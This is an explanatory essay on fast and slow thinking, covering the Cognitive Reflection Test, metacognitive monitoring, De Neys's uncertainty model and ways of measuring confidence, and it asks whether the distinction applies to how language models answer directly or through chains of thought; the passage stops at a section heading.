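# Fast and slow thinking, metacognition, and whether the distinction applies to large language models

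## Kahneman's two systems, and how a language model produces an answer

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into intuition, which is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and deliberation, which is slow and takes effort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous outside the field, calling them System 1 and System 2 respectively. Metacognition is the related ability to judge one's own thinking and act on that judgement, for instance by rechecking an answer that seems doubtful. Researchers now also apply these terms to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can either answer a question at once or write out a series of steps first.

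### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard example is a short arithmetic problem. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

The first answer that occurs to almost everyone is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

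In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gave a simple explanation for the wrong answer. The sum of $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size, so many people answer 10 cents without thinking further. At Princeton, 47 of the 93 students who tried the problem got it wrong, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan.

Those figures came from Kahneman's collaborator Shane Frederick. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), Frederick combined the problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Each problem has an intuitive lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind first.

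| Problem | Intuitive lure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? | Day 24 | Day 47 |

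Frederick had several reasons to think that the lure comes to mind first, even in people who get the answer right. People who answered wrongly mostly gave the same wrong answers. In the margins of the question sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the other way around. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92% of others would solve it, while people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. And people did much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same and the numbers are more awkward, but 37 cents does not split into two tempting amounts.

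Between 2003 and 2005 Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. The average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, just under half of those tested got all three. The problems require some skill with numbers, so a low score doesn't prove that someone failed to check. But a person who writes down 10 cents has not checked, because adding the two prices would expose the mistake.

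### System 1, System 2 and the order in which they work

*Of 2 Minds*, a *Scientific American* reprint of the opening chapter of Kahneman's 2011 book, defines the two systems. System 1 operates quickly and automatically, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. It covers tasks such as understanding a simple sentence, hearing anger in a voice or knowing that 2 + 2 is 4. System 2 covers mental work that needs attention, such as filling out a tax form or multiplying 17 by 24. The multiplication requires remembering the method, following its steps in order and keeping track of intermediate results. This is a strain, and the person's pupils widen. It also interferes with other effortful activities, so Kahneman advised against attempting it while turning left into dense traffic.

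In Kahneman's account, System 1 constantly supplies impressions, while System 2 mostly idles. A person normally accepts an intuitive answer with little or no change, and only sometimes stops to correct it or work out a different one. Kahneman described this acceptance as an endorsement by System 2, so when someone answers 10 cents, intuition has produced a wrong answer and deliberation has failed to catch it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he put much of the blame on the failure to catch it, because checking would have taken only a few seconds. The book reports error rates above 50% on the bat-and-ball problem at Harvard, MIT and Princeton, and above 80% at less selective universities.

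Some problems have no intuitive answer to accept or reject. Frederick's example is the square root of 19,163, which a person has to calculate from the beginning. The bat-and-ball problem is harder in one respect, because there is no obvious sign that a calculation is necessary.

Kahneman and Frederick also proposed that many intuitive errors come from what they called attribute substitution. A person asked about one thing answers about something related that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. The Nobel lecture describes an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whose description fits the stereotype of someone in a small technical field. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked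 the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

The experimenters had told this last group that the description came from unreliable tests taken years earlier, so the students should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, their rankings of likelihood matched the rankings of resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. That correlation is between group averages over just nine fields, so it doesn't show how any one student reasoned. Still, it is hard to see how the two rankings could agree so closely if the students had considered the number of people in each field.

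The bat-and-ball error fits the same pattern if people read "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1". In that easier problem, the ball does cost 10 cents.

### From Wason and Evans to Kahneman's book

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, traced the general idea of fast and slow thinking back at least to antiquity. The modern theories of reasoning began in the 1970s, and one starting point was a 1975 paper by the British psychologists Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Wason had invented a puzzle with four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The right choice is A and 7, because a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule.

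*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that only around 10% of people choose correctly. People typically choose A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions, yet they justify their choice by the logic of the task. Wason and Evans proposed that one process produces the choice and another produces the explanation.

Other researchers developed similar theories about learning, social judgement and decision making, often without knowing of one another's work. In 1999 the Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich listed about a dozen of them in a table and gave its two columns the neutral names System 1 and System 2. Kahneman, who began studying errors of intuition with Amos Tversky in 1969, later adopted the names from Stanovich and his colleague Richard West. His 2011 book introduced them to a general audience.

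In the opening chapter, Kahneman calls the systems "fictitious characters" and denies that either is located in a particular part of the brain. Saying that System 2 does multiplication is shorthand for the facts that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and is accompanied by dilated pupils. Kahneman explicitly says that such a sentence describes multiplication but does not explain it. Likewise, calling part of a language model its System 1 does not explain how that part works.

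Stanovich and Evans have since replaced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" with "Type 1 and Type 2 processes", because they think the old labels wrongly suggest that the mind has exactly two systems. For most purposes the two pairs of names are interchangeable.

### What defines the two types, and what only tends to go with them

Lists of differences between the two types can have a dozen entries or more. Type 1 processes are supposed to be fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and Type 2 processes slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. Evans and Stanovich argued that most of these features are only correlates, which often accompany one type but do not define it. They kept a much shorter list of defining features.

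By their definition, Type 2 thinking requires working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, as people do when they imagine the consequences of a decision they have not made. Type 1 processes make minimal demands on working memory. They are also autonomous, meaning that they run whenever the right trigger appears, without higher-level control. For example, a literate adult who looks at a word in a familiar language can hardly avoid reading it.

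The other features do not always match the type of processing. A person who applies a rule in working memory quickly and carelessly is thinking fast, but this is still Type 2. Correctness does not reliably separate the types either, since a chess master's first idea is usually a strong move, while someone who deliberates with a false rule will reach a false conclusion. Evans and Stanovich held that both types have conscious and unconscious aspects. They did expect bias to go with Type 1 processing when familiar cues mislead and a good answer takes abstract reasoning. The CRT creates these conditions on purpose, which makes it a useful test but a poor guide to how often intuition fails in ordinary life.

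De Neys disputes even this more careful version's assumption that some answers are beyond intuition. In *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, Beucler and De Neys (2026) object to the popular view that deliberation is the remedy for intuitive error.

### Metacognition: monitoring and control

If people have two ways of thinking, something must determine when they go beyond the fast one. Kahneman proposed that System 2 does this by monitoring intuitive answers, though rather laxly. Psychologists who study metacognition describe this process in more general terms.

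The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. Most researchers use the framework of Nelson and Narens (1990), which divides mental processes into two connected levels. At the object level a person learns, remembers and solves problems, and at the meta-level the person keeps track of how that is going. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object level, and through control it starts, stops or changes the work there. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) explains the distinction in everyday terms: people use what they know to solve problems and make plans, and they also observe themselves doing so and adjust their thinking.

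A student preparing for an exam judges that she knows chapter three but not chapter four, which is monitoring, and spends the evening on chapter four, which is control. In the bat-and-ball problem, the object level produces the answer 10 cents. Monitoring produces some degree of confidence in that answer, which psychologists call the feeling of rightness, and control is the decision to write the answer down or check it.

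The two can fail separately. Someone may feel sure of a wrong answer and see no reason to check it, or may vaguely sense that something is off and answer anyway. A wrong answer on the CRT does not show which of these happened. Checking and solving are also different abilities, since a person can notice that 10 cents looks suspicious and still not manage the algebra.

### How a language model produces an answer

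In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kahneman said that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was more like System 1 than System 2. It matched patterns and anticipated what would happen next, but he thought it could not reason. The comparison has since become more complicated, mainly because some language models now write out long chains of reasoning.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word like "ball" is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. To write a reply, the model goes through the same cycle again and again:

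1. Software splits the text so far into tokens and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. The numbers go through all the layers of the model in order. There are often dozens of layers, and in each one the model combines what it has computed for a token with what it has computed for the tokens before it.
3. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities: if token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all tokens j.
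4. Software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. In the standard design, the number of layers is fixed, so the model uses as many to complete the phrase "bread and" as to produce the first digit of the answer to a difficult calculation.

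Suppose a user gives a model the bat-and-ball problem and asks for only the number. The model has to produce this direct answer in a single forward pass, or in a few if the number takes up several tokens. Any working has to happen inside the layers, because the model has written down no intermediate steps that it could use.

The model can also write some steps before it answers. It might write that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, then that 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, then that 2x = 0.10. These steps are a chain of thought. Each token in it becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so by the time the model gets to the answer, it only has to halve 0.10. The chain also adds computation, since 500 extra tokens mean about 500 extra passes. The model keeps some intermediate results from earlier passes, but only the token that the software picked goes from the end of one pass back to the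 beginning of the next.

A language model uses the same network whether it answers directly or writes a chain of thought first. The chain of thought adds passes through the network and gives later passes more text to use. The written steps may not be what led to the answer, so researchers need to test their "faithfulness", the degree to which the answer came from those steps.

At first, users often had to ask for a chain of thought or show the model worked examples. Developers train reasoning models to write one without being asked, using reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. They typically give the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and let it attempt each one many times. They then adjust the model so that the kinds of attempts that ended in a correct answer become more likely. The resulting chains can be thousands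 of tokens long, and in them the model often goes back to revise an earlier step. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed.

Direct answers and chains of thought resemble fast and slow thinking, partly because any chain of thought takes longer than a direct answer and proceeds one step at a time. In Evans and Stanovich's scheme, however, slowness and serial order are only correlates of Type 2 thinking. It is less clear whether the written tokens do for a model what working memory does for a person, or whether a direct answer is autonomous in the way that reading a familiar word is. It is also unclear whether a chain of thought involves metacognition. A person who crosses out 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem has noticed a mistake, but a model that arrives at 5 cents after several lines of algebra may not have detected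 anything.

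## How people notice that an answer may be wrong and decide to think longer

A person working on the bat-and-ball problem can have doubts at several points, and Ackerman and Thompson (2017) give the feelings involved separate names. The feeling of rightness comes with the first answer. The feeling of error is the sense of having made a mistake. Final confidence is a person's estimate of the chance that their final answer is correct. Researchers have paid particular attention to the feeling of rightness because it comes early enough to affect whether a person keeps thinking.

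### Answering the same question twice

Someone who gives the right answer after 20 seconds may have worked it out slowly or may have had it in mind from the start. Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook used a two-response procedure in a 2011 paper to separate first thoughts from later ones. Participants read a logical argument and quickly judged it with the first answer that came to mind. They rated how right that answer felt, then saw the same argument again and took as long as they liked to give a second answer. This let the researchers measure deliberation by how long people spent rethinking and by whether they changed their answer.

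Thompson and colleagues found that answers felt more right when they came quickly. When an answer felt right, people spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it.

*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) reports the same pattern in 40 students at the University of Waterloo. Each student judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises, regardless of whether the student believed them. For example, one argument concluded that tigers are carnivores because tigers eat meat and meat-eating animals are carnivores. The students rated their first answers on a seven-point scale.

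Students tended to spend longer rethinking answers that felt less right (the average correlation was −0.44). They gave first answers they later changed an average rating of 3.9, compared with 5.4 for those they kept. They also spent about 20 seconds rethinking when they changed an answer and 11 seconds when they did not.

These results fit the idea that a weak feeling of rightness makes people think longer, but they don't prove it. A difficult argument could make a student less confident and also take longer to work through, without the lower confidence causing the longer thinking. The extra thinking also didn't help much. In the trials under normal conditions, students got 62.7% right the first time and 63.1% the second time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

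### Why a wrong answer can feel right

People cannot directly tell whether their answers are correct, so the feeling of rightness has to depend on other cues, such as fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, found that the speed of a first answer reliably predicted how right it felt. This held both for logical inferences and for problems like Tom W., where a description of a person competes with information about how common each group is.

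People might notice how quickly an answer came to mind, though, or how long it took to give it. Stewart and colleagues tested this by slowing down the computer mouse in half of the trials, which added about three seconds to each first response. The average feeling of rightness hardly changed (5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one). The researchers calculated that the data were almost six times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it had one. So people seem to respond to how easily they think of an answer. Fluency explains only part of the feeling of rightness, however, since the correlation between that feeling and the time students took to start moving the mouse was just −0.17.

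Fluency is often a sensible cue. Most adults answer 2 + 2 faster than 17 × 24, and they are more likely to get it right. But the bat-and-ball problem makes a wrong answer easy to produce, which may be why the people in Frederick's studies who answered 10 cents thought the problem was so easy. Similarly, in Wason's card puzzle, people choose the cards mentioned in the rule faster than other cards, feel more certain about them and spend less time reconsidering them, even though one of those cards, the 3, is a wrong choice.

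If ease makes people trust an answer, making a problem harder to read might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the CRT, printed in a faint, hard-to-read font for half of them. Of the students who read the normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read the faint one. The finding suggested a very simple way to make people think, and it became well known partly because Kahneman described it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

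In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that people took slightly longer over the hard-to-read versions but scored no better. Thompson and colleagues had earlier found a benefit on the CRT only among people with high cognitive ability, but the pooled analysis showed no benefit even for them. Struggling to read the words is apparently different from struggling to find an answer, and only the second has a well-supported link to the feeling of rightness.

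### Conflict detection and the Moses illusion

People can feel less sure than usual of an answer that still seems right. When this happens because an intuitive but wrong answer clashes with the correct one, psychologists call it conflict detection. They test for it by checking whether people are less confident or slower on trick questions than on ordinary ones, even when they fall for the trick.

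A well-known trick question is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although in the Bible it was Noah who built the Ark. Many of them know this, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the mistake. Paying people to answer correctly makes only a small difference.

In the traditional account, people who answer "two" do not notice anything wrong, and avoiding the mistake takes deliberation. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested this in three experiments with De Neys's group in Paris. Participants first answered under a strict deadline while doing a working-memory task, such as holding a pattern in mind, which left them little time or capacity to deliberate. They then answered again without either restriction.

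People who wrongly answered "two" were less confident than they were when they answered ordinary questions correctly. Their confidence was already lower when they gave their first answers, so the difference probably didn't come from checking. Some participants also avoided the trick without deliberating, which matters for the dispute over exclusivity, the assumption that some answers require deliberation.

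People's lower confidence may have reflected only a vague sense that something about the question was odd, rather than any thought of Noah. However, Beucler also found that both accuracy and the drop in confidence tended to depend on how closely the wrong name was related in meaning to the right one. Moses is easy to mistake for Noah because both are Old Testament figures whose stories involve God and water, whereas hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon. General unease about strange questions would not obviously produce this pattern. More likely, people's knowledge of the story affected their confidence but was not strong enough to change their answer.

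In at least some cases, then, people who give the lure have some sense that it may be wrong (monitoring) but don't go on to reconsider it (control).

### De Neys's model of when deliberation starts

De Neys sees a logical problem with Kahneman's idea that System 2 monitors intuitive answers. Deliberation takes effort, so people need a way to decide when it is worthwhile. But if they have to deliberate to make that decision, they have already started. In a 2023 paper, he therefore proposes that people decide intuitively when to start deliberating.

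In the model, a question can bring several intuitive answers to mind, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The strength reflects how well a person has learned to connect the answer with that kind of question, and it can rise and fall over a few moments. An automatic process continuously compares the strengths of the competing answers. For two answers with strengths I₁ and I₂, De Neys suggests this formula for uncertainty:

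U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Two equally strong answers produce the maximum uncertainty of 1, while one strong answer with no competing answer produces very little. When U reaches a threshold, the person starts to deliberate.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The invented numbers below show how the model works for the bat-and-ball problem and for an easier version in which the bat simply costs $1, so 10 cents is correct.

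| Situation | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier version | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | The person answers 10 cents, correctly |
| Standard problem, weak rival | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | The person answers 10 cents, with some doubt |
| Standard problem, strong rival | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The person starts to deliberate |
| The same person after checking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | The person stops and answers 5 cents |

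The second row matches what Beucler found with the Moses question. The competing answer is strong enough to lower confidence but too weak to trigger deliberation, so the person notices a conflict and still gives the lure. How often this happens could vary between people because they differ in how well they have learned the correct principle or in their thresholds for deliberating.

Once deliberation starts, a person may suppress one of the answers, work through a calculation or look for reasons to support an answer they already like. Whatever they do changes the strengths of the answers, and the automatic process recalculates U. Deliberation stops when U drops below the threshold.

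Thinking does not necessarily reduce uncertainty. Someone who looks for a reason to believe "10 cents" and can't find one may trust that answer less, so its strength drops from 0.8 to 0.7. If the strength of "5 cents" stays at 0.6, uncertainty (U) rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the person keeps thinking. Deliberation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a person may find a bad argument for "10 cents" and stop there.

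The same formula covers questions with only one intuitive answer or none. If there is only one, the difference equals its strength, so a weak answer leaves a person uncertain. If nothing comes to mind, as with the square root of 19,163, both strengths are zero and U is 1, so the person has to calculate.

De Neys presents the formula as a first attempt and points out one of its weaknesses himself. Two faint intuitions with strengths of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two powerful ones with strengths of 0.9, although the conflict between the powerful ones seems more worth resolving. He suggests that one could multiply by both strengths:

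U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

This gives 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the powerful pair. But U is now 0 when no answer comes to mind, so the model would wrongly predict that people never start to calculate the square root of 19,163. A better formula would have to distinguish a trivial conflict from having no answer at all.

The model also depends on the correct answer being available to intuition in some form, because an intuition with zero strength cannot conflict with another. This is part of why De Neys rejects exclusivity and why the model is controversial.

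### Objections from researchers on metacognition

Psychologists who study metacognition replied that they already had a theory of this kind. *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring* (Newman and Thompson, 2023) mainly objects that uncertainty is roughly the reverse of the feeling of rightness. Thompson had proposed years earlier that a weak feeling of rightness prompts deliberation, and that conflict between answers can weaken it. On this view, De Neys had described a special case of a broader theory. De Neys agreed that the ideas overlap, but answered that appealing to fluency or a weak feeling of rightness doesn't explain why an answer feels less right when nothing external has signalled a problem. Competing intuitions are meant to explain that.

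Newman and Thompson also pointed out that people can be very sure that something is wrong. Someone may not know that the capital of Botswana is Gaborone but still be certain that it isn't Edinburgh. A firefighter may suddenly feel that something is badly wrong and that everyone has to leave the building. The critics think a model with a single scale of uncertainty can't account for these feelings.

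De Neys replied that the model can represent a clearly wrong answer as one with very low strength. This produces high uncertainty, so the person starts looking for a better answer. He saw no need to add separate feelings of rightness, wrongness and error unless experiments showed that they had different effects on deliberation.

The model works fairly well for the task of naming Botswana's capital, but less well as a description of what the person knows. "Edinburgh" has a low strength for someone who is sure it is wrong, but so does the name of an unfamiliar town that might well be right. The firefighter is also a difficult case, because high uncertainty (U) should lead to deliberation, yet the firefighter leaves at once. One could treat "get out" as a strong intuition, which would make U low, but then the model would need to include where that intuition came from.

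In *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023) objected that the deliberation threshold is mysterious. How long people think depends on many things besides the strength of competing answers, including time pressure, instructions to reason logically, anxiety and how much a person enjoys thinking. People also rely on beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that a subject is beyond their expertise. These beliefs can be wrong, so a theory of when people deliberate also has to explain when their judgement misleads them.

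De Neys accepted that the model needs to include individual differences and outside influences, and suggested that some of them could raise or lower the threshold. It is less clear which influences are real. Another critic, Daphna Oyserman, cited an experiment in which people did better on the CRT after seeing photographs of an odd wedding, with purple and green clothes and a cake decorated with cogs, than after seeing a conventional one. Because the effect of hard-to-read fonts did not replicate, it would be wise to replicate this effect before changing a theory to fit it.

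### How people decide to stop

The original model also doesn't explain why people give up, guess or say "I don't know". If deliberation continues as long as uncertainty stays above a fixed threshold, a person who never resolves a question should never stop thinking about it.

Ackerman and Morsanyi favour the diminishing criterion model, which Ackerman proposed in 2014. In this model, people start with a target level of confidence and lower it the longer they think. They also limit how long they are willing to spend on a question.

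Suppose someone initially wants to be 90% sure before answering, and this standard falls by 10 percentage points every ten seconds. After ten seconds they have an answer that they are 60% sure of, but the standard is 80%, so they keep thinking. If they make no further progress, they give the same answer after 30 seconds because the standard has fallen to 60%, even though they are no more confident in it.

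Now suppose they are never more than 20% sure of any answer and their limit is one minute. The standard is still 30% when time runs out, so they may prefer to leave the question unanswered or ask someone for help.

People answer easy questions early, when they still require high confidence, and settle for doubtful answers later, when they require less. A long period of thought is therefore not a sign of high confidence. Under an older type of model, in which the required confidence is fixed, people would keep thinking until they were as confident about a difficult question as about an easy one.

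De Neys said that the diminishing criterion model might be a good way to develop his suggestion that people lose interest in a problem over time. He had speculated that this could happen because the intuitive answers all weaken. In his basic formula, however, weakening both answers can have the opposite effect. If strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 both fall by half, the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and U rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The version that multiplies by the strengths avoids this, but it fails when no answer comes to mind. A falling standard or a time limit seems a simpler solution.

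Thinking longer doesn't always lead to better answers. Beucler and De Neys describe a large meta-analysis they did with colleagues on how often people corrected an initial biased answer. Longer thinking mostly helped people who were not very prone to bias, and it did not substantially increase the chance of a correction among the most biased reasoners.

### Testing the idea with computational models

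De Neys's model has two kinds of thinking and a signal that starts the slower kind. Braem, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, accept the signal but question whether it has to start a different kind of thinking. They prefer to think of both fast and slow decisions as a gradual collection of evidence. A person chooses an answer once the evidence for it reaches a boundary, and uncertainty can raise the boundary, so the person collects more evidence before deciding. People could learn from experience when collecting more evidence is useful.

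In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) tried to test such ideas with data from two-response experiments. They built six versions of a race model, in which evidence for the correct answer and evidence for the lure build up separately, and whichever reaches a boundary first determines the response. The lure usually wins if its evidence builds up faster.

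The six models differed in what could change between the quick first answer and the slower second one:

- In the default model, nothing changes. The same settings govern both answers.
- Other models allow a change in how quickly evidence builds up, or in how strongly the two answers inhibit each other. This represents the traditional idea that deliberation works differently from intuition.
- The remaining models make the changes depend on how confident the person was in the first answer. In one of them, confidence affects the boundary, much as Braem and colleagues suggested.

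The default model fitted best for around 70% of participants and reproduced the main patterns in their response times, accuracy and confidence. The model in which confidence affects the boundary fitted better for a minority.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that low confidence triggers a different kind of thinking. It also gives some support to the concern about the correlations in two-response experiments. If the evidence for both answers builds up slowly, a person could be unsure of the first answer and slow to give the second without the doubt causing the delay.

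Purcell and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and they were still checking whether their method could reliably recover a model's settings from data. They also compared the models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra settings. The penalty helps avoid needless complexity, but a small real difference between the two answers may not be enough for a more complicated model to score better. A race model also describes how someone chooses between answers, not how they come up with them, so two people could produce similar response times even if only one of them did any algebra.

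### Measuring how well people judge their own answers

Doubt is more useful when it falls on wrong answers, whatever causes it. Researchers distinguish two ways confidence can be accurate.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get six right. After each question, they say how likely their answer is to be correct. Anna says 60% every time. Ben says 90% for each of his six right answers and 80% for each of his four wrong ones.

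Anna is perfectly calibrated because her confidence matches the share of answers she gets right. But she is equally confident in all ten answers, so her confidence doesn't help her find her mistakes. She has no metacognitive sensitivity, which is the ability to tell your own right answers from your wrong ones.

Ben has perfect sensitivity, since he is always more confident when he is right. Someone who knew this could accept his 90% answers and reject the rest. But his calibration is poor, because his average confidence is (6 × 90% + 4 × 80%) ÷ 10 = 86%, while his accuracy is only 60%. Someone who took his 80% at face value would trust four wrong answers.

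Servajean and Servajean (2026) explain in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* why sensitivity is hard to measure. A common measure, called type 2 AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 1 and Anna scores 0.5, the score expected from rating answers at random. But this score also depends on how good people are at the task, so a higher score may mean better metacognition or just more skill. Someone who is almost guessing will get some answers right by luck, and even perfect self-knowledge would not let them tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, because the two feel much the same.

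To deal with this, psychologists first measure skill at the task. Suppose that the task is to decide whether each of a series of arguments is valid. The hit rate is the share of valid arguments that a person calls valid, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invalid arguments that the person also calls valid. The standard measure of skill, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

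The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A person who says "valid" 84% of the time, whether or not the argument is valid, has a d′ of 1 − 1 = 0, so people don't appear skilled just because they say "valid" a lot.

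Researchers then measure sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. They calculate the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the information behind each answer when judging confidence, would need to produce ratings like the person's. This value is called meta-d′, and dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio.

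Someone with a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.75. Their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, so they have lost some of the available information. Another person, with a d′ and a meta-d′ of 1.0, has an M-ratio of 1. This person is worse at judging arguments and has less informative confidence ratings overall, but makes full use of the information they have. The ratio can exceed 1 if a person gets new information after answering, for instance by noticing a slip.

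Recent work has cast doubt on whether the M-ratio is independent of both skill and a general tendency towards high or low confidence, as researchers originally hoped. It also relies on assumptions about how evidence varies from one question to the next, and it suits tasks with two possible answers. It would not work directly for the bat-and-ball problem, where people can write down any price. Servajean and Servajean use it to study language models on simple two-choice tasks.

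None of these numbers measures whether people act on their confidence. If Ben rechecked an answer only when he was less than 70% sure, he would recheck nothing and keep all four mistakes, despite his perfect sensitivity. With a cut-off of 85%, he would recheck only the four wrong answers. Anna would recheck all ten of hers with a cut-off of 70%.

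## What psychologists dispute about the two systems

Purcell and colleagues could explain most people's first and second answers without assuming two kinds of thinking. Their result bears on an older dispute about whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind and, if so, what each can do without the other.

Evans and Stanovich defend the view that there are two distinct types of thinking. De Neys keeps the distinction but rejects exclusivity, the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation and others only from intuition. Several critics deny that thinking divides into two types. The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts that slow thinking is distinctive but believes people produce it by repeatedly using fast thinking.

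### The argument over lists of features

Critics first questioned the long lists of features that supposedly separate the two types of thinking. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the features on each list do not always occur together. For example, a practised typist hardly thinks about individual keys, which sounds like intuition, but types on purpose and can stop at any moment, which sounds like deliberation.

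In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the features attributed to the two systems do not come in two fixed sets. If they did, six features with two possible values each would occur in only two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both come from following rules.

One of De Neys's example problems helps illustrate the view that all judgement follows rules. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large one 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On this view, these people are using an easy rule ("choose the tray with more red marbles"), while others use a harder rule that compares proportions.

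Evans and Stanovich replied that the critics were attacking a composite theory that nobody holds. They knew of no specific theory in which all the features had to occur together, and they doubted that any theory in psychology could meet a standard that allowed only two of 64 possible combinations of features. Their own theory needs only a few defining features, chiefly the demand on working memory. They accepted some of the blame for the confusion. Stanovich had counted 23 dual-process theories by 2004, and both had earlier tried to group such theories into one family.

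They considered the point about rules true but irrelevant to whether one mechanism or two produce people's judgements, because any process that a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism of dual-process theories in 2018. They focused on four features: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient, meaning that it uses little mental capacity. They argued that nobody had shown that these features occur together, and that there were good reasons to think they don't. Five dual-process theorists, including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that a dual-process theory could rest on a single defining feature, regardless of whether the others occurred with it.

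In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a defining feature cannot generate predictions if it correlates with nothing else, so a theory built on it is not a theory. They also quoted passages in which four of the five researchers had described the types as clusters of features, such as by calling Type 1 processing fast, autonomous and unconscious. In *Hoist by its own petard* (2023), they concluded that the "systems do not exist."

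Their objection would defeat a theory with only one isolated feature, but Evans and Stanovich also make predictions. They expect thinking that uses working memory to be slower and to be associated with higher intelligence, and they specify when. In Wason's card puzzle, for example, more intelligent people do better when the cards show abstract letters and numbers. This advantage largely disappears when the cards describe certain realistic situations, which people can get right without much effort. The critics have a stronger case against the popular version of the theory, in which a quick answer is enough to infer that the thinking was also unconscious and error-prone.

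In Evans and Stanovich's model, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation sometimes intervenes. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that this model looks much like the single-process theory they reject. To distinguish the two theories, researchers need evidence that slow thinking is more than fast thinking with extra effort.

### Evidence for two types

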